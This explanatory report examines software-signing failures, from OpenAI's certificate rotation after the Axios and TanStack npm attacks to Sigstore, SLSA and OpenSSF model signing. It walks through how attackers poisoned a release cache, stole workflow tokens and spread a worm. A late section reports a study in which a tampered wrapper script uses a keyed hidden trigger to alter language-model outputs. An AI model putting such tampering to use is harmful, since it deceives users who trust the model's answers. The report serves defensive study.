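| | Axios, March | TanStack, May |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Malware ran in a job with access to the Mac signing key | Malware got into repositories that held signing keys for several platforms |
| Theft | Unlikely, in OpenAI's judgment | Attackers took some credentials, but OpenAI doesn't specify which |
| Misuse | OpenAI found none | OpenAI found none |

OpenAI based its judgment about the first case mainly on the order of events within the job. If the malware had finished running before the job loaded the key, there would have been nothing to steal. But the backdoor was designed to keep running and contact the attackers' server for instructions every 60 seconds, so it could have been active when the job loaded the key. OpenAI doesn't give the times of these events or specify the "other mitigating factors" it cites, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

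Theft is a more serious possibility in the second case, since the attackers did take credentials from repositories that held signing keys. They also had a market for stolen material. The alleged attackers offered to sell internal code from the French AI company Mistral on the day of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack*.

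OpenAI looked for misuse by reviewing every notarization of software under the exposed Mac certificates, and found nothing unexpected. This is good evidence that nobody had notarized malware in its name, because all notarization goes through Apple. It is only weak evidence that nobody had signed malware without notarizing it, because a thief can sign software on their own computer without leaving any record at Apple or OpenAI, and the malware is then discovered only if someone finds a copy. The same is true of Windows programs, which don't need notarization.

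### Why OpenAI delayed revocation

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 31 March | 11 May |
| Announcement of new certificates and a block on new notarizations under the old ones | 10 April | 13 May |
| Revocation of the old Mac certificate | 8 May | 12 June (planned) |
| Time from attack to revocation | 38 days | 32 days |

The certificate authorities that issue Windows code-signing certificates would have had only 24 hours to revoke a stolen key's certificate, but Apple evidently allowed more time. The delay was defensible because macOS by default requires both a valid signature and a notarization ticket. Once Apple stopped notarizing software under the old certificate, a thief could still sign a fake ChatGPT app but could no longer get a ticket for it. Genuine copies kept working because they already had tickets.

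In CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs warned that Gatekeeper would let through malware signed with a stolen OpenAI certificate. This was a real danger in the days before the block. Afterwards, Gatekeeper would have stopped a newly signed fake unless the user overrode the warning.

During the grace period, an impostor with the key could still have distributed a fake installer with instructions for overriding Gatekeeper, like the MacSync installer. The signature could also have helped malware get past company allowlists, which are lists of programs that employees may run. OpenAI told businesses that its Team ID had not changed, so allowlists that identify its apps by Team ID might not need updating. Malware signed with the old key would have had the same Team ID, so an allowlist based only on Team ID would have allowed it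 until the revocation.

The events of May suggest how immediate revocation would have affected users. Mac users who had missed the deadline saw a message that ChatGPT "contains malware", as OSXDaily's *Mac Saying ChatGPT is Malware* reports, and macOS moved the app to the Trash. heise online's *Alleged malware* adds that the warning sometimes appeared on its own after a restart. OpenAI had written that revocation might block new downloads and first-time launches, so the effect on installed apps seems to have been broader than OpenAI expected. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, one user wondered whether Apple and OpenAI were feuding, and an Apple support engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's statement.

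These users had had four weeks to update. If OpenAI had revoked the certificate on 10 April, almost everyone with its Mac apps could have had the same experience. An app that won't open can't update itself, so they would have had to find a new installer while OpenAI was warning people about fake ones. People who see false malware warnings may also learn to ignore real ones.

Invented figures can show when waiting makes sense. Suppose a million Macs have the old app and 90% of them would update within the grace period. Immediate revocation would then send an extra 900,000 people to look for an installer. If one in 1,000 got a fake, 900 would be infected. Waiting does harm only if someone has stolen the key. If there is a 5% chance of that, waiting is worse only if a thief would infect more than 18,000 people whom immediate revocation would have protected (900 divided by 0.05). That seems unlikely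 when each of them has to override a warning. If the chance is 50%, the threshold falls to 1,800.

The case for delaying revocation was therefore weaker in May than in April, although OpenAI gave almost the same explanation both times. It also promised to revoke sooner if it saw malicious activity, but an attacker who used a stolen key against a few chosen targets might have gone unnoticed for a month.

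### NVIDIA's stolen certificates

In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole about a terabyte of data from the chip company NVIDIA and published some of it, including two code signing certificates and their keys. In this case the keys were certainly stolen, and anyone could download them. According to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*, the first malware signed with the certificates appeared one day after the leak. Threatpost lists remote-control programs, a Windows driver and the password-collecting tool Mimikatz among the signed files.

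Both leaked Nvidia certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. A signature made with them in 2022 should have failed a full check, but Windows made an exception for drivers so that hardware wouldn't stop working when a certificate expired. The exception covered certificates issued before 29 July 2015, and ThreatDown notes that one of the two qualified by two days. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that all the malware seen until then used the certificate that had expired in 2014.

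Microsoft requires its own signature on new kernel drivers, a second check somewhat like notarization, but because of the exception this didn't stop drivers signed with NVIDIA's old keys. Microsoft could have blocked the certificates, but that might also have disabled NVIDIA's genuine drivers for older hardware. Instead, David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, advised administrators to set rules for which NVIDIA drivers their computers would load. Mike Parkin of the security company Vulcan Cyber told Threatpost that most Windows users lacked the skill to do this.

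The CA later revoked at least one of the certificates. Sophos (2022) described attackers linked to the Cuba ransomware group who signed a malicious driver with a leaked NVIDIA certificate, then switched to one from Microsoft. Sophos notes that Windows reports an error when a driver's certificate has been revoked, which may be why the attackers switched. Microsoft's signature wasn't a reliable check either, since the attackers had obtained it for their malware.

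No comparable wave of malware followed OpenAI's two incidents. This fits OpenAI's view that nobody stole the key in March, but it doesn't rule out theft, because a thief who keeps a key private attracts far less attention than one who publishes it.

### What hardware key storage protects

Lapsus$ could publish NVIDIA's keys because they were stored as ordinary files. An intruder can't copy a key from a hardware security module, a device that signs the digests other computers send to it. The rules now require Windows publishers to use such hardware. But in *New private key storage requirements for code signing certificates* (2023), a thread on Adobe's forum, a developer complained that Adobe's tool for signing plugins still needed a key file.

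These rules don't cover Developer ID keys, which Apple lets developers keep as files, but they make it unclear what OpenAI's repositories held for Windows. It could have been a key from before the rules changed, or a login for a service that signs files with a key stored in hardware.

A company can also separate signing from building. The build job sends the finished app to a signing service on another system, and only that system can use the key. If OpenAI had done this in March, the malicious version of Axios would have run in a job that didn't have the key. The service can log every signature. After an intrusion, the company can compare the log with its releases and, if everything matches, change the login and keep the certificate. Mac users might then not have needed to update.

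Adobe already had such a system in 2012, with its keys in hardware security modules in guarded rooms. The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012) describes how intruders took over a build server that was allowed to request signatures. They then submitted malware the same way Adobe submitted its own programs. Adobe confirmed that the key had never left the hardware, according to iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*. It learned of the problem only when it received two malicious tools with its signature.

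Adobe could limit the damage by choosing a revocation date. Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) dates the malicious signatures to 25 and 26 July. On 4 October, Adobe revoked the certificate for everything signed after 10 July, a cutoff about two weeks before the first known misuse. Older programs with timestamps could keep working, and Adobe released newly signed versions of the others. A log of signatures makes such a date easier to choose, but someone who has copied a key can sign files for months without the owner knowing. OpenAI told Windows users that they didn't need to do anything. It doesn't explain why, but it may have planned a similar revocation for Windows.

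Hardware storage thus lets an intruder sign files only while they have access to the signing system. To prevent misuse during that time, Adobe had people check offline that each file was Adobe software before the system signed it. This check would catch a password-stealing tool that doesn't belong among a company's products, but it would be much less likely to catch a backdoor like SUNBURST, which was hidden inside a genuine SolarWinds update.

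## Sigstore and the TanStack packages

OpenAI replaced its certificates in 2026 because malware had reached the places where the company kept or used its private keys. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, creates a new key each time a developer signs and discards it afterwards, so developers don't need to store one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) backs the project, and Sigstore lists Google, Red Hat, Chainguard, GitHub and Purdue University as contributors. npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI, use Sigstore.

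On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. All of them had valid Sigstore signatures in the name of TanStack's own release process.

### Signing with a temporary key

Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes how a developer signs a file:

1. The signing program generates a new key pair.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub. The provider issues a token, a short signed statement of who has logged in.
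3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that binds the key to the account, and records the certificate in a public log.
4. The program signs the file with the private key.
5. It sends the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log of signatures, which returns a signed record of the time.

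The program then throws the private key away. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to the blog post *Signing is for the bad days* (2026). Rekor's record timestamps the signature. If Fulcio issues a certificate at 14:00 and Rekor records the signature at 14:03, the signature stays valid after 14:10, but a thief who finds the key at 14:11 can't make a signature that passes the same check.

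An automated build can sign this way too. GitHub runs "workflows", scripts in a project's repository that test and release its software. A workflow can get a token from GitHub that identifies the repository, the workflow file and the branch, and Fulcio puts those details in the certificate instead of a person's email address. The signature usually covers a provenance attestation, which records a package's hash and where and how the package was built.

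npm also accepts these tokens as permission to publish, an arrangement known as trusted publishing. The owners of a package tell npm which workflow may release it, and then no longer need to store an npm password in their build system. *Signing is for the bad days* points out that someone who copies the whole repository learns which identity to impersonate but finds no credential to steal. To get the token, an attacker has to run code inside the workflow during the few minutes when the token exists. The TanStack attackers did exactly this.

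### The public log

Rekor can prove that it holds a signature without sending anyone the whole log. It does this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, A to H, Rekor hashes each entry and combines the hashes in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH. It then combines those to get ABCD and EFGH, and combines these two into a single root hash, which it signs.

To prove that C is in the log, Rekor sends the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The verifier hashes C and combines the result with D to get CD, then with AB to get ABCD, and then with EFGH to get a root. If this matches the root Rekor signed, C is in the log, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that leads to the same root.

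Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with 2^30 entries (about 1.07 billion) needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 960 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries would take up about 34 gigabytes.

The tree also reveals changes to old entries. Suppose a monitor (a program that watches the log) saved the root ABCD when the log contained only A to D. Once the log has eight entries, Rekor sends the monitor EFGH, and the monitor checks that ABCD and EFGH combine to give the new root. If the log's operator has altered B in the meantime, the check will fail. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so monitors also need to compare the roots they receive.

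These checks let people discover abuse, but they don't prevent it. Sigstore's developers work through what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system:

| Attacker controls | What the attacker can do | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's account | Sign files in that developer's name | The developer, by watching the logs |
| Fulcio | Get certificates in anyone's name | The people named, by watching the logs |
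| Rekor | Make signatures from outside a certificate's validity period look valid, or hide real ones | Monitors, if the log's history changes or copies of it differ |
| Sigstore's root keys | Replace any part of the system | Monitors, perhaps |

The root keys are the hardest to take over. Five people in different places and organisations each hold one offline, and any change to the system's main keys requires signatures from three of them.

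### Checking for the expected identity

To verify a file, a computer checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the signature matches the file, and that Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid. It must also compare the name in the certificate with the expected name, and check which provider vouched for that name. Anyone with an email account at a supported provider can get a Fulcio certificate, so without this comparison a valid signature shows only that someone signed the file.

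| File | Check for any valid signature | Check for a signature by TanStack's release workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine TanStack release | Passes | Passes |
| Malicious copy that a stranger signed with their own account | Passes | Fails |
| Malicious TanStack release of 11 May | Passes | Passes |

The user has to get the expected name from somewhere else. PyPI suggests watching for a sudden change in the repository or workflow that a project's releases come from, because it may mean someone has taken control of the project. This doesn't help with the first installation, when there is no earlier release to compare.

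Software can also skip part of the comparison without the user's knowledge. In July 2026, the security company Corgea (2026) described a flaw in sigstore-js, Sigstore's JavaScript library. Users could require certain extra fields in the certificate to have particular values, but the library ignored that requirement. Version 4.1.1 fixed the problem.

### The attack on TanStack

TanStack makes libraries for building websites. One of them, react-router, has more than 12.7 million weekly downloads, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). TanStack's *Postmortem*, published on the day of the attack, explains how malware got into the project's releases.

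An attacker from outside the project proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. One of the project's automated jobs ran the proposed code before any maintainer had approved it, and the code left altered files in a storage area that the release workflow also used. The attacker then removed the visible changes and closed the proposal. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from someone else, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code.

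The code took the workflow's token and published directly to npm. No one had stolen a TanStack maintainer's npm password. TanStack's summary states that the publishing workflow "was not compromised", but GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) says more accurately that nobody had modified it. The attacker's code ran during the workflow's normal steps.

| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:29 | The altered files enter the shared storage |
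| 19:15 | The release workflow starts |
| 19:20:39 | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 19:20:47 | The first workflow run ends in failure |
| 19:26:14 | The second set of malicious versions appears |
| 19:26:20 | The second workflow run ends in failure |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack publicly |
| About 21:00 | TanStack begins marking all 84 versions as unsafe |

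The malware collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed it. It was also a worm that used any package-publishing credentials it found to release infected versions of other packages. SecurityWeek's *TanStack, Mistral AI, UiPath Hit in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* counted more than 400 malicious versions of 170 packages. The affected companies included OpenAI and the monitoring company Grafana Labs, which also faced a ransom demand. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reported that the intruders had got no further than the company's GitHub environment.

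### How outsiders noticed

TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. Its postmortem gives the delay as about 20 minutes, but the timeline in the same document suggests it was 24 minutes after the second set of packages was published and 29 after the first. The summary credits Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity with the discovery, while the timeline credits a researcher with the username carlini. They may have found the malware independently.

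Automated scanners were faster still, flagging all 84 versions within six minutes of publication, according to Snyk. Their contents made the packages look suspicious. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, compared a clean version of one package with an infected one without relying on signatures. The number of files had risen from 101 to 124 and the unpacked size from 0.9 to 3.2 megabytes, mostly because of one large scrambled file that wasn't on the package's own list of contents.

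TanStack was also lucky that the malware broke the project's tests. This made the workflow skip its normal publishing step and report a failure, yet new packages appeared anyway. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used set of security levels for software builds, recommends an alert for this combination. Both runs ended within eight seconds of the packages' appearance on npm, so the alert could have reached TanStack almost half an hour before the researcher's report. But an attacker who left the tests working would not have triggered it, and TanStack thinks such an attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

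Watching Rekor would probably have helped less, because its entries listed the workflow that always signs TanStack's packages. They also appeared just after maintainers had accepted changes, when people would expect new releases.

### What was true in the attestations

The attestations on the malicious packages accurately named the TanStack/router repository, its release workflow, the main branch and a computer run by GitHub, and they linked to the workflow run. But the attacker's code had added its own files inside the workflow, after the last maintainer review. The packages were therefore not what TanStack's developers had written and meant to release, though a user might have concluded from the attestations that they were.

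Sigstore's developers guarantee that the signer logged in with the named identity at the stated time, which they call "useful but relatively minimal". They explicitly do not guarantee that the signer should have been able to log in, that the signer should have signed the file, or that the file is "good".

Some of the advice that followed the attack would not have stopped it. Snyk sensibly urged projects to let npm accept releases only from a particular workflow and branch, rather than from anywhere in a repository. But according to TanStack's postmortem, the malicious packages were published using a permission for the release workflow on the main branch, so a stricter rule about the workflow's name would have let them through. SLSA also promotes signed evidence that someone has reviewed the source code. This wouldn't have caught the attack either, because the maintainers never accepted the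 malicious code into the main branch.

### The claim of "Build Level 3"

Kurmi and Snyk both wrote that the malicious packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, the highest level for builds. The SLSA project disputes this, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. An impostor who uploads a package from another repository therefore can't make it look as though it came from TanStack's. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other and from its own secrets. SLSA lists three things that must be impossible:

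- One build puts false entries into stored files that another build uses.
- A build gets access to the service's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build influences the environment of a later one.

According to SLSA, all three happened at TanStack. The confusion is understandable, because the level is a property of the service that runs the build. None of the fields that Kurmi reproduces from an attestation gives the level, so to work it out, a reader has to know which service built the package and what that service guarantees.

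SLSA has an interest in showing that its top level, Level 3, would have worked, but its argument holds for this attack, which depended on one build leaving files for another. SLSA also concedes that isolating builds can't help when the source code or build instructions are themselves malicious. Projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by handing the build to a shared workflow that someone else maintains, which shifts some of the power to do damage from the project's own developers to whoever controls that workflow.

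GitHub has since made this kind of attack harder. According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (2026), GitHub had closed the direct route by 26 June, so jobs started by untrusted outsiders can no longer write to the storage that release workflows use.

### The packages that the worm infected later

The packages infected after TanStack's may also have had valid attestations, but this is less certain. Kurmi found that the malware could use a stolen workflow token to get a real certificate from Fulcio and then write a provenance attestation. Snyk is more cautious, saying the provenance "appears to be" valid and that the worm forges it with keys it generates itself. But every Sigstore program generates its own keys, so this doesn't show that the attestations were fake. They would be valid if Fulcio had certified the keys and Rekor had recorded the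 signatures. Patch Day Alert, a security news site, considered the question unsettled.

The answer probably differs from package to package. If the worm ran in a project's release workflow, it could steal a token and get a certificate with the right name. A token from another workflow would produce a valid signature with the wrong name, which a check for the expected identity would catch. A developer's own computer would normally have no workflow token, and this may have been the situation at Mistral. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* traces the company's infected packages to a developer's device. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) adds that the malicious Python release had no matching version in Mistral's source repository, which suggests that someone published it outside the normal process.

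The next wave came on 19 May, when attackers used a maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of 323 packages, many from the AntV family of charting tools. VentureBeat (2026) reported that 633 of these versions "passed Sigstore provenance verification" with certificates obtained through the maintainer's account. An npm account alone would not be enough to get these certificates, because Fulcio needs a token from a login provider or a workflow. Snyk's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026) says only that the malware "can" get certificates with stolen workflow tokens, and doesn't report checking the attestations on individual packages.

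It is well established that TanStack's 84 versions had valid attestations, and plausible that some of the other infected packages did too. Someone with copies of the infected packages could settle this by looking up each one's hash in Rekor and reading the name in the certificate.

### SolarWinds and independent builds

SolarWinds had signed the SUNBURST backdoor six years earlier. Intruders had placed a program on the company's build server that swapped in a changed source file while its Orion software was compiling. The program then restored the original, so developers who looked at the source code would have seen nothing wrong.

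In both the SolarWinds and TanStack cases, the signature correctly identified the organisation whose build system had produced the files, but neither organisation knew what the files contained. Sigstore would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the build server would have requested a temporary certificate just as it used the permanent one.

The security company FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor in December 2020, about nine months after the first altered update, while investigating a break-in at the company. Someone reported the TanStack malware after about half an hour. npm packages are public and several companies scan new ones as they appear, whereas few outsiders examined Orion updates. SUNBURST was also built to stay hidden in a few valuable networks, while the TanStack worm was built to steal and spread as much as it could at once.

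A second, independent build can expose this kind of tampering. *Signing is for the bad days* describes how this could work with in-toto, a system in which a project signs a plan of its build steps and each step generates a signed record of its input and output files. The plan can require two separate builders to compile the same source and get identical results. At SolarWinds, the second builder would have produced a program without the backdoor, and the mismatch would have stopped the release. SLSA recommends a similar arrangement, with outside organisations rebuilding public packages on their own systems. A clean rebuild of TanStack's code would not have contained the extra files.

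Two untampered builds of the same source often differ in small ways, such as a date stored in the file. Developers have to remove these differences before they can treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering. Rebuilding also can't reveal malicious code in the source itself, because both builders would compile it.

An academic paper on in-toto examined 30 real attacks, and the blog post reports that in-toto would have caught almost all of them. That judgment was made in hindsight and assumes that each project had written a suitable plan and that users had checked it.

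### Whether provenance is still worth checking

Nine days before the TanStack attack, a JavaScript developer argued in *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) that provenance is "worse than useless" once an attacker has taken over a maintainer's computer, because it makes malware look credible. The attackers who tricked the maintainer of Axios had also tried to trick this developer.

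The TanStack case supports his warning, but Axios is a poor example of it. He describes the malicious Axios version's provenance as valid, while SafeDep found that the attackers had bypassed the project's automated build and its attestations. A computer set to require an attestation from the usual workflow would have rejected that version. The attackers might have responded by starting the real workflow from the maintainer's account, as he suggests, but they would have had to put their code in the public repository or tamper with the build.

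Provenance also helps people investigate an attack. In December 2024 attackers published infected versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image recognition. *Signing is for the bad days* recounts how PyPI used Sigstore's log to show that the first of them came from the project's real workflow. Investigators could therefore rule out a stolen password and focus on the build. The attackers released a second set with an old password that nobody had cancelled, and those versions had no attestations.

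Computers can use a missing attestation as a warning only if the project normally provides one. Registries have gotten more projects to provide them by making signing automatic. PyPI used to let developers upload signatures made with PGP, an older system in which they manage their own keys, but stopped because almost nobody could verify the signatures. Since November 2024, projects that use trusted publishing and PyPI's standard upload tool have produced attestations by default, so their developers don't have to learn anything or look after a key (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024).

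Verification is less automatic than signing. npm shows a checkmark on its website for packages with provenance, but it checks the records on a user's computer only when the user runs a separate command. SLSA acknowledges that few organisations can check every attestation for all the packages they depend on. It proposes that a trusted party check them and publish a signed summary, which gives users one more party to trust. A count of signed packages would therefore greatly overstate how many installations a bad signature would stop.

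Other measures would have worked against the TanStack packages despite their valid signatures. TanStack complained that nobody reviews individual releases once a workflow has permission to publish. VentureBeat recommends that two people approve each release of any package with more than 10,000 weekly downloads. This would have stopped the attacker's code from publishing on its own, though many packages have only one maintainer.

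Recent versions of npm also let users set a minimum package age, a setting that OpenAI's signing job lacked in March. A one-day minimum would have kept out the malicious TanStack packages and those of 19 May, which researchers began reporting about 40 minutes after the first one appeared. The delay works even if every user adopts it, because the scanning companies examine packages as soon as they are published. A one-day delay would not have protected SolarWinds' customers, who would have needed to wait nine months.

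## The OpenSSF Model Signing specification

Developers can also use Sigstore to sign machine-learning models. A downloadable model is usually a folder rather than a single file. Its largest files contain the weights, the learned numbers used to compute the model's output. Smaller files describe the model's structure and how to split text into the units it processes. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a specification for signing such a folder as a whole.

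Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the team that trains a model is usually not the one that deploys it. Between the two, the files often pass through a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where people share models. Without a signature, users can't tell whether the files on the hub are the ones that came out of training. Google (2025), which developed the signing software with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, wants users to be able to verify that the model in an application is exactly the one the developers created.

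### From a folder to one signature

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older signing methods suit models poorly. If a developer signs each file separately, the signatures stay valid even when someone combines weights from one release with the tokenizer (the file for splitting text) from another. If the developer instead signs one archive of all the files, users have to download and hash the whole archive even when they need only part of it.

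OMS uses a signed list of files instead. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and it works like this:

1. The signing program hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path in the folder with its digest.
2. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for signed claims about software.
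3. It signs the statement and puts both into an envelope, so that the list and its signature can't get separated.
4. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves the result as one file, by default model.sig.

The signature is "detached", meaning it is stored in its own file and leaves the model files unchanged. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that storing the signature inside the model would have required adapting a growing number of model formats.

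The specification lets signers choose how to prove who they are:

| Method | What the signer looks after | What the verifier must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key | The matching public key |
| Self-signed certificate | A private key and a certificate | That certificate |
| Certificate from a CA | A private key and a certificate | Which CA to trust and which name to expect |
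| Sigstore | A login | The account name and the login provider |

Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in the name of a famous laboratory, so the last column matters more than whether a signature is present. Sigstore's *Releases* records that version 1.1.0 of the software added support for keys in hardware devices.

### Signing and changing a small model

Suppose a developer wants to release a folder with four files. The digests here are invented and shortened:

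| Path | Size | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | 5 GB | 4f1a… |
| weights-2.safetensors | 5 GB | 9c07… |
| config.json | 1 KB | d3e8… |
| tokenizer.json | 2 MB | 61b5… |

The developer signs the list of file hashes. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* explains that a user who downloads the folder and model.sig runs the verification program, which checks the signature on the list and then hashes the files again. CoSAI writes that the signature is valid only if every file's hash matches the list.

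Now suppose that someone changes the folder before the user checks it. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that aren't on the list, so there are two results for each change:

| Change | Normal check | Check that ignores unlisted files |
|---|---|---|
| Alter one weight in weights-2.safetensors | Fails | Fails |
| Rename config.json to settings.json | Fails | Fails |
| Swap the names of the two weight files | Fails | Fails |
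| Add a file called extra.safetensors | Fails | Passes |
| Edit .gitattributes, a settings file for the version-control program Git | Passes | Passes |

Altering one weight changes only a few bytes out of 5 GB, but the file's digest no longer matches. Renaming a file doesn't change its digest, but the manifest then lists a path that no longer exists. In a Red Hat demonstration with one of IBM's Granite models, deleting config.json caused verification to fail with a "signature mismatch".

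The option to ignore unlisted files is convenient for people who keep their own notes or scripts in the folder, but it could let an attacker get unsigned weights loaded. When a folder contains weights in several formats, some programs load a particular format by default. An attacker could add weights in that format without changing the signed ones, and verification would still pass.

An attacker who alters a weight could re-sign the folder, but Sigstore verification requires the user to specify the expected account, so it would reject the new signature. The attacker could more simply delete model.sig, and only a user who knows that the developer signs its releases would find the missing file suspicious.

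The verification program also has to report its result correctly. In version 1.0 of the command-line tool, a failed verification could still print a success message and return a success exit code. An automated system that checked only the exit code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### What lies outside the signature

By default, the software skips Git's own files, and a signer can exclude others, such as a README. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, exclusions are meant for files that don't affect the model's behavior or that the developer won't distribute. The software doesn't check whether an excluded file meets either condition. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has also recorded which files the signer excluded, and verifiers can skip the same ones automatically. A user therefore has to read the manifest to find out which files a successful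 verification covered.

The manifest covers code only if it is in the folder, which excludes the library that loads the model, the graphics driver and the application around them. A signed configuration file may also cause the loader to fetch code or additional weights from elsewhere, and the signature doesn't cover those files. Similarly, Apple's notarization of MacSync covered the downloader but not the script it fetched.

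A signed file can still be risky to open. Pickle, an older format for storing weights, lets a file run code when a program opens it. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that an organisation might apply even to models with valid signatures.

The system prompt, the instructions that a company puts before each conversation, is normally part of the application too. Two companies can run the same signed model with different system prompts and get very different answers. If a model runs on someone else's servers, users can't verify anything with OMS, because they receive only the answers. Sharif notes in a draft internet standard that Sigstore signs model files in storage but covers neither the model's outputs nor the origin of its training data.

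Someone may change a model file after it has been checked. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

### Conjunctive Poisoning

An experiment by Arif, Lou and Zheng, published in August 2026 as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, shows what can happen when a company signs a model's weights but not the files around them. They left the models alone and altered the script that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer (the wrapper) and a settings file that the script reads.

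The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper and stored two digests in the settings file, one of the marker, computed with a secret key, and one of the wrapper itself. Each time the wrapper ran, it recomputed both. If both matched, it altered the model's finished answer, for example by adding a banner. Otherwise, it left the answer unchanged. Someone who read only the settings file would have seen two meaningless strings of characters.

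The researchers tested this on fifteen models. For the five in their main test, they measured how often the altered output was still visible, first without any defense and then with signatures that covered the weights and software packages but not the two altered files:

| Model | No defense | Partial signing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 91% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 79% |
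| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 82% |

Partial signing reduced the success rate, which is odd because checking the weights shouldn't affect what an unsigned script does to the answer. The researchers attribute rates below 100% to differences in how programs displayed and read the answers, and to filtering by the defenses, but a signature check doesn't filter text. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that partial signing helps.

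The wrapper acts after the model has answered and would work in much the same way with any model, so the number of models matters less than it seems. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is still useful because that model runs on OpenAI's servers, so its users have no weights to verify and the wrapper is one of the few parts they can check.

Ordinary performance tests would probably have missed the change. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on six of the seven test sets, and rose on one of those six. Only the score for image captions fell noticeably, because the added text became part of the caption.

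Arif and colleagues write that signing the full bundle, including the wrapper and the settings file, blocks the attack "by construction", since the altered files would no longer match the signed list. But the user has to check that the signature is the original developer's. In the researchers' scenario, an attacker adds the altered files to a harmless model and uploads it again, and that attacker could sign the whole new bundle under another name.

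The attack is also harder to carry out than its success rates suggest. The secret key isn't in either file, so the attacker has to get it onto the machine that runs the wrapper, for example as a system setting. An attacker who can do that may have easier options, such as a wrapper with a plain malicious instruction, which would need no key but would be more likely to be noticed by people who read the script.

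Arif and colleagues also propose comparing the wrapper with a trusted digest each time it runs. This would catch changes made after the user verified the download.

### The cost of hashing very large models

Signing a list of digests takes a fraction of a second. Hashing takes much longer, because the computer has to read every byte of the model, both to sign it and to verify it.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. They give the model's size as about 8.6 GB, so the slowest hash ran at roughly a third of a gigabyte per second. At that speed, a 100 GB model would take about five minutes and a 1 TB model about 50. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs similarly report that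 CPUs need several minutes for 100 GB and can need tens of minutes for models close to 1 TB.

A few minutes of checking hardly matters to someone who downloads a model once, but it matters more to a company that starts many copies a day and wants to check each one. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking before every use because insiders can tamper with stored models. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

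The OMS software can already save time by splitting files into 1 GB pieces and hashing several at once. For a 100 GB model, hashing eight pieces at a time would cut the five minutes to about 40 seconds, if the disk could supply the data fast enough. The manifest would still be tiny, with around 100 entries for the weights.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. It divides them into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sigstore's public log uses. Their fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain for the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, the default in OMS, it was at most 30 times as fast on the same graphics card, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. On an A100, a data center GPU,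 the SHA-256 gain reached 52 times.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The researchers' baseline hashes a file from beginning to end, so it can't divide the work among their CPU's 64 cores. The OMS software's parallel mode would have been a harder test. The largest model they tried, GPT2-XL, is also less than a tenth of the size of the 100 GB models for which speed matters most.

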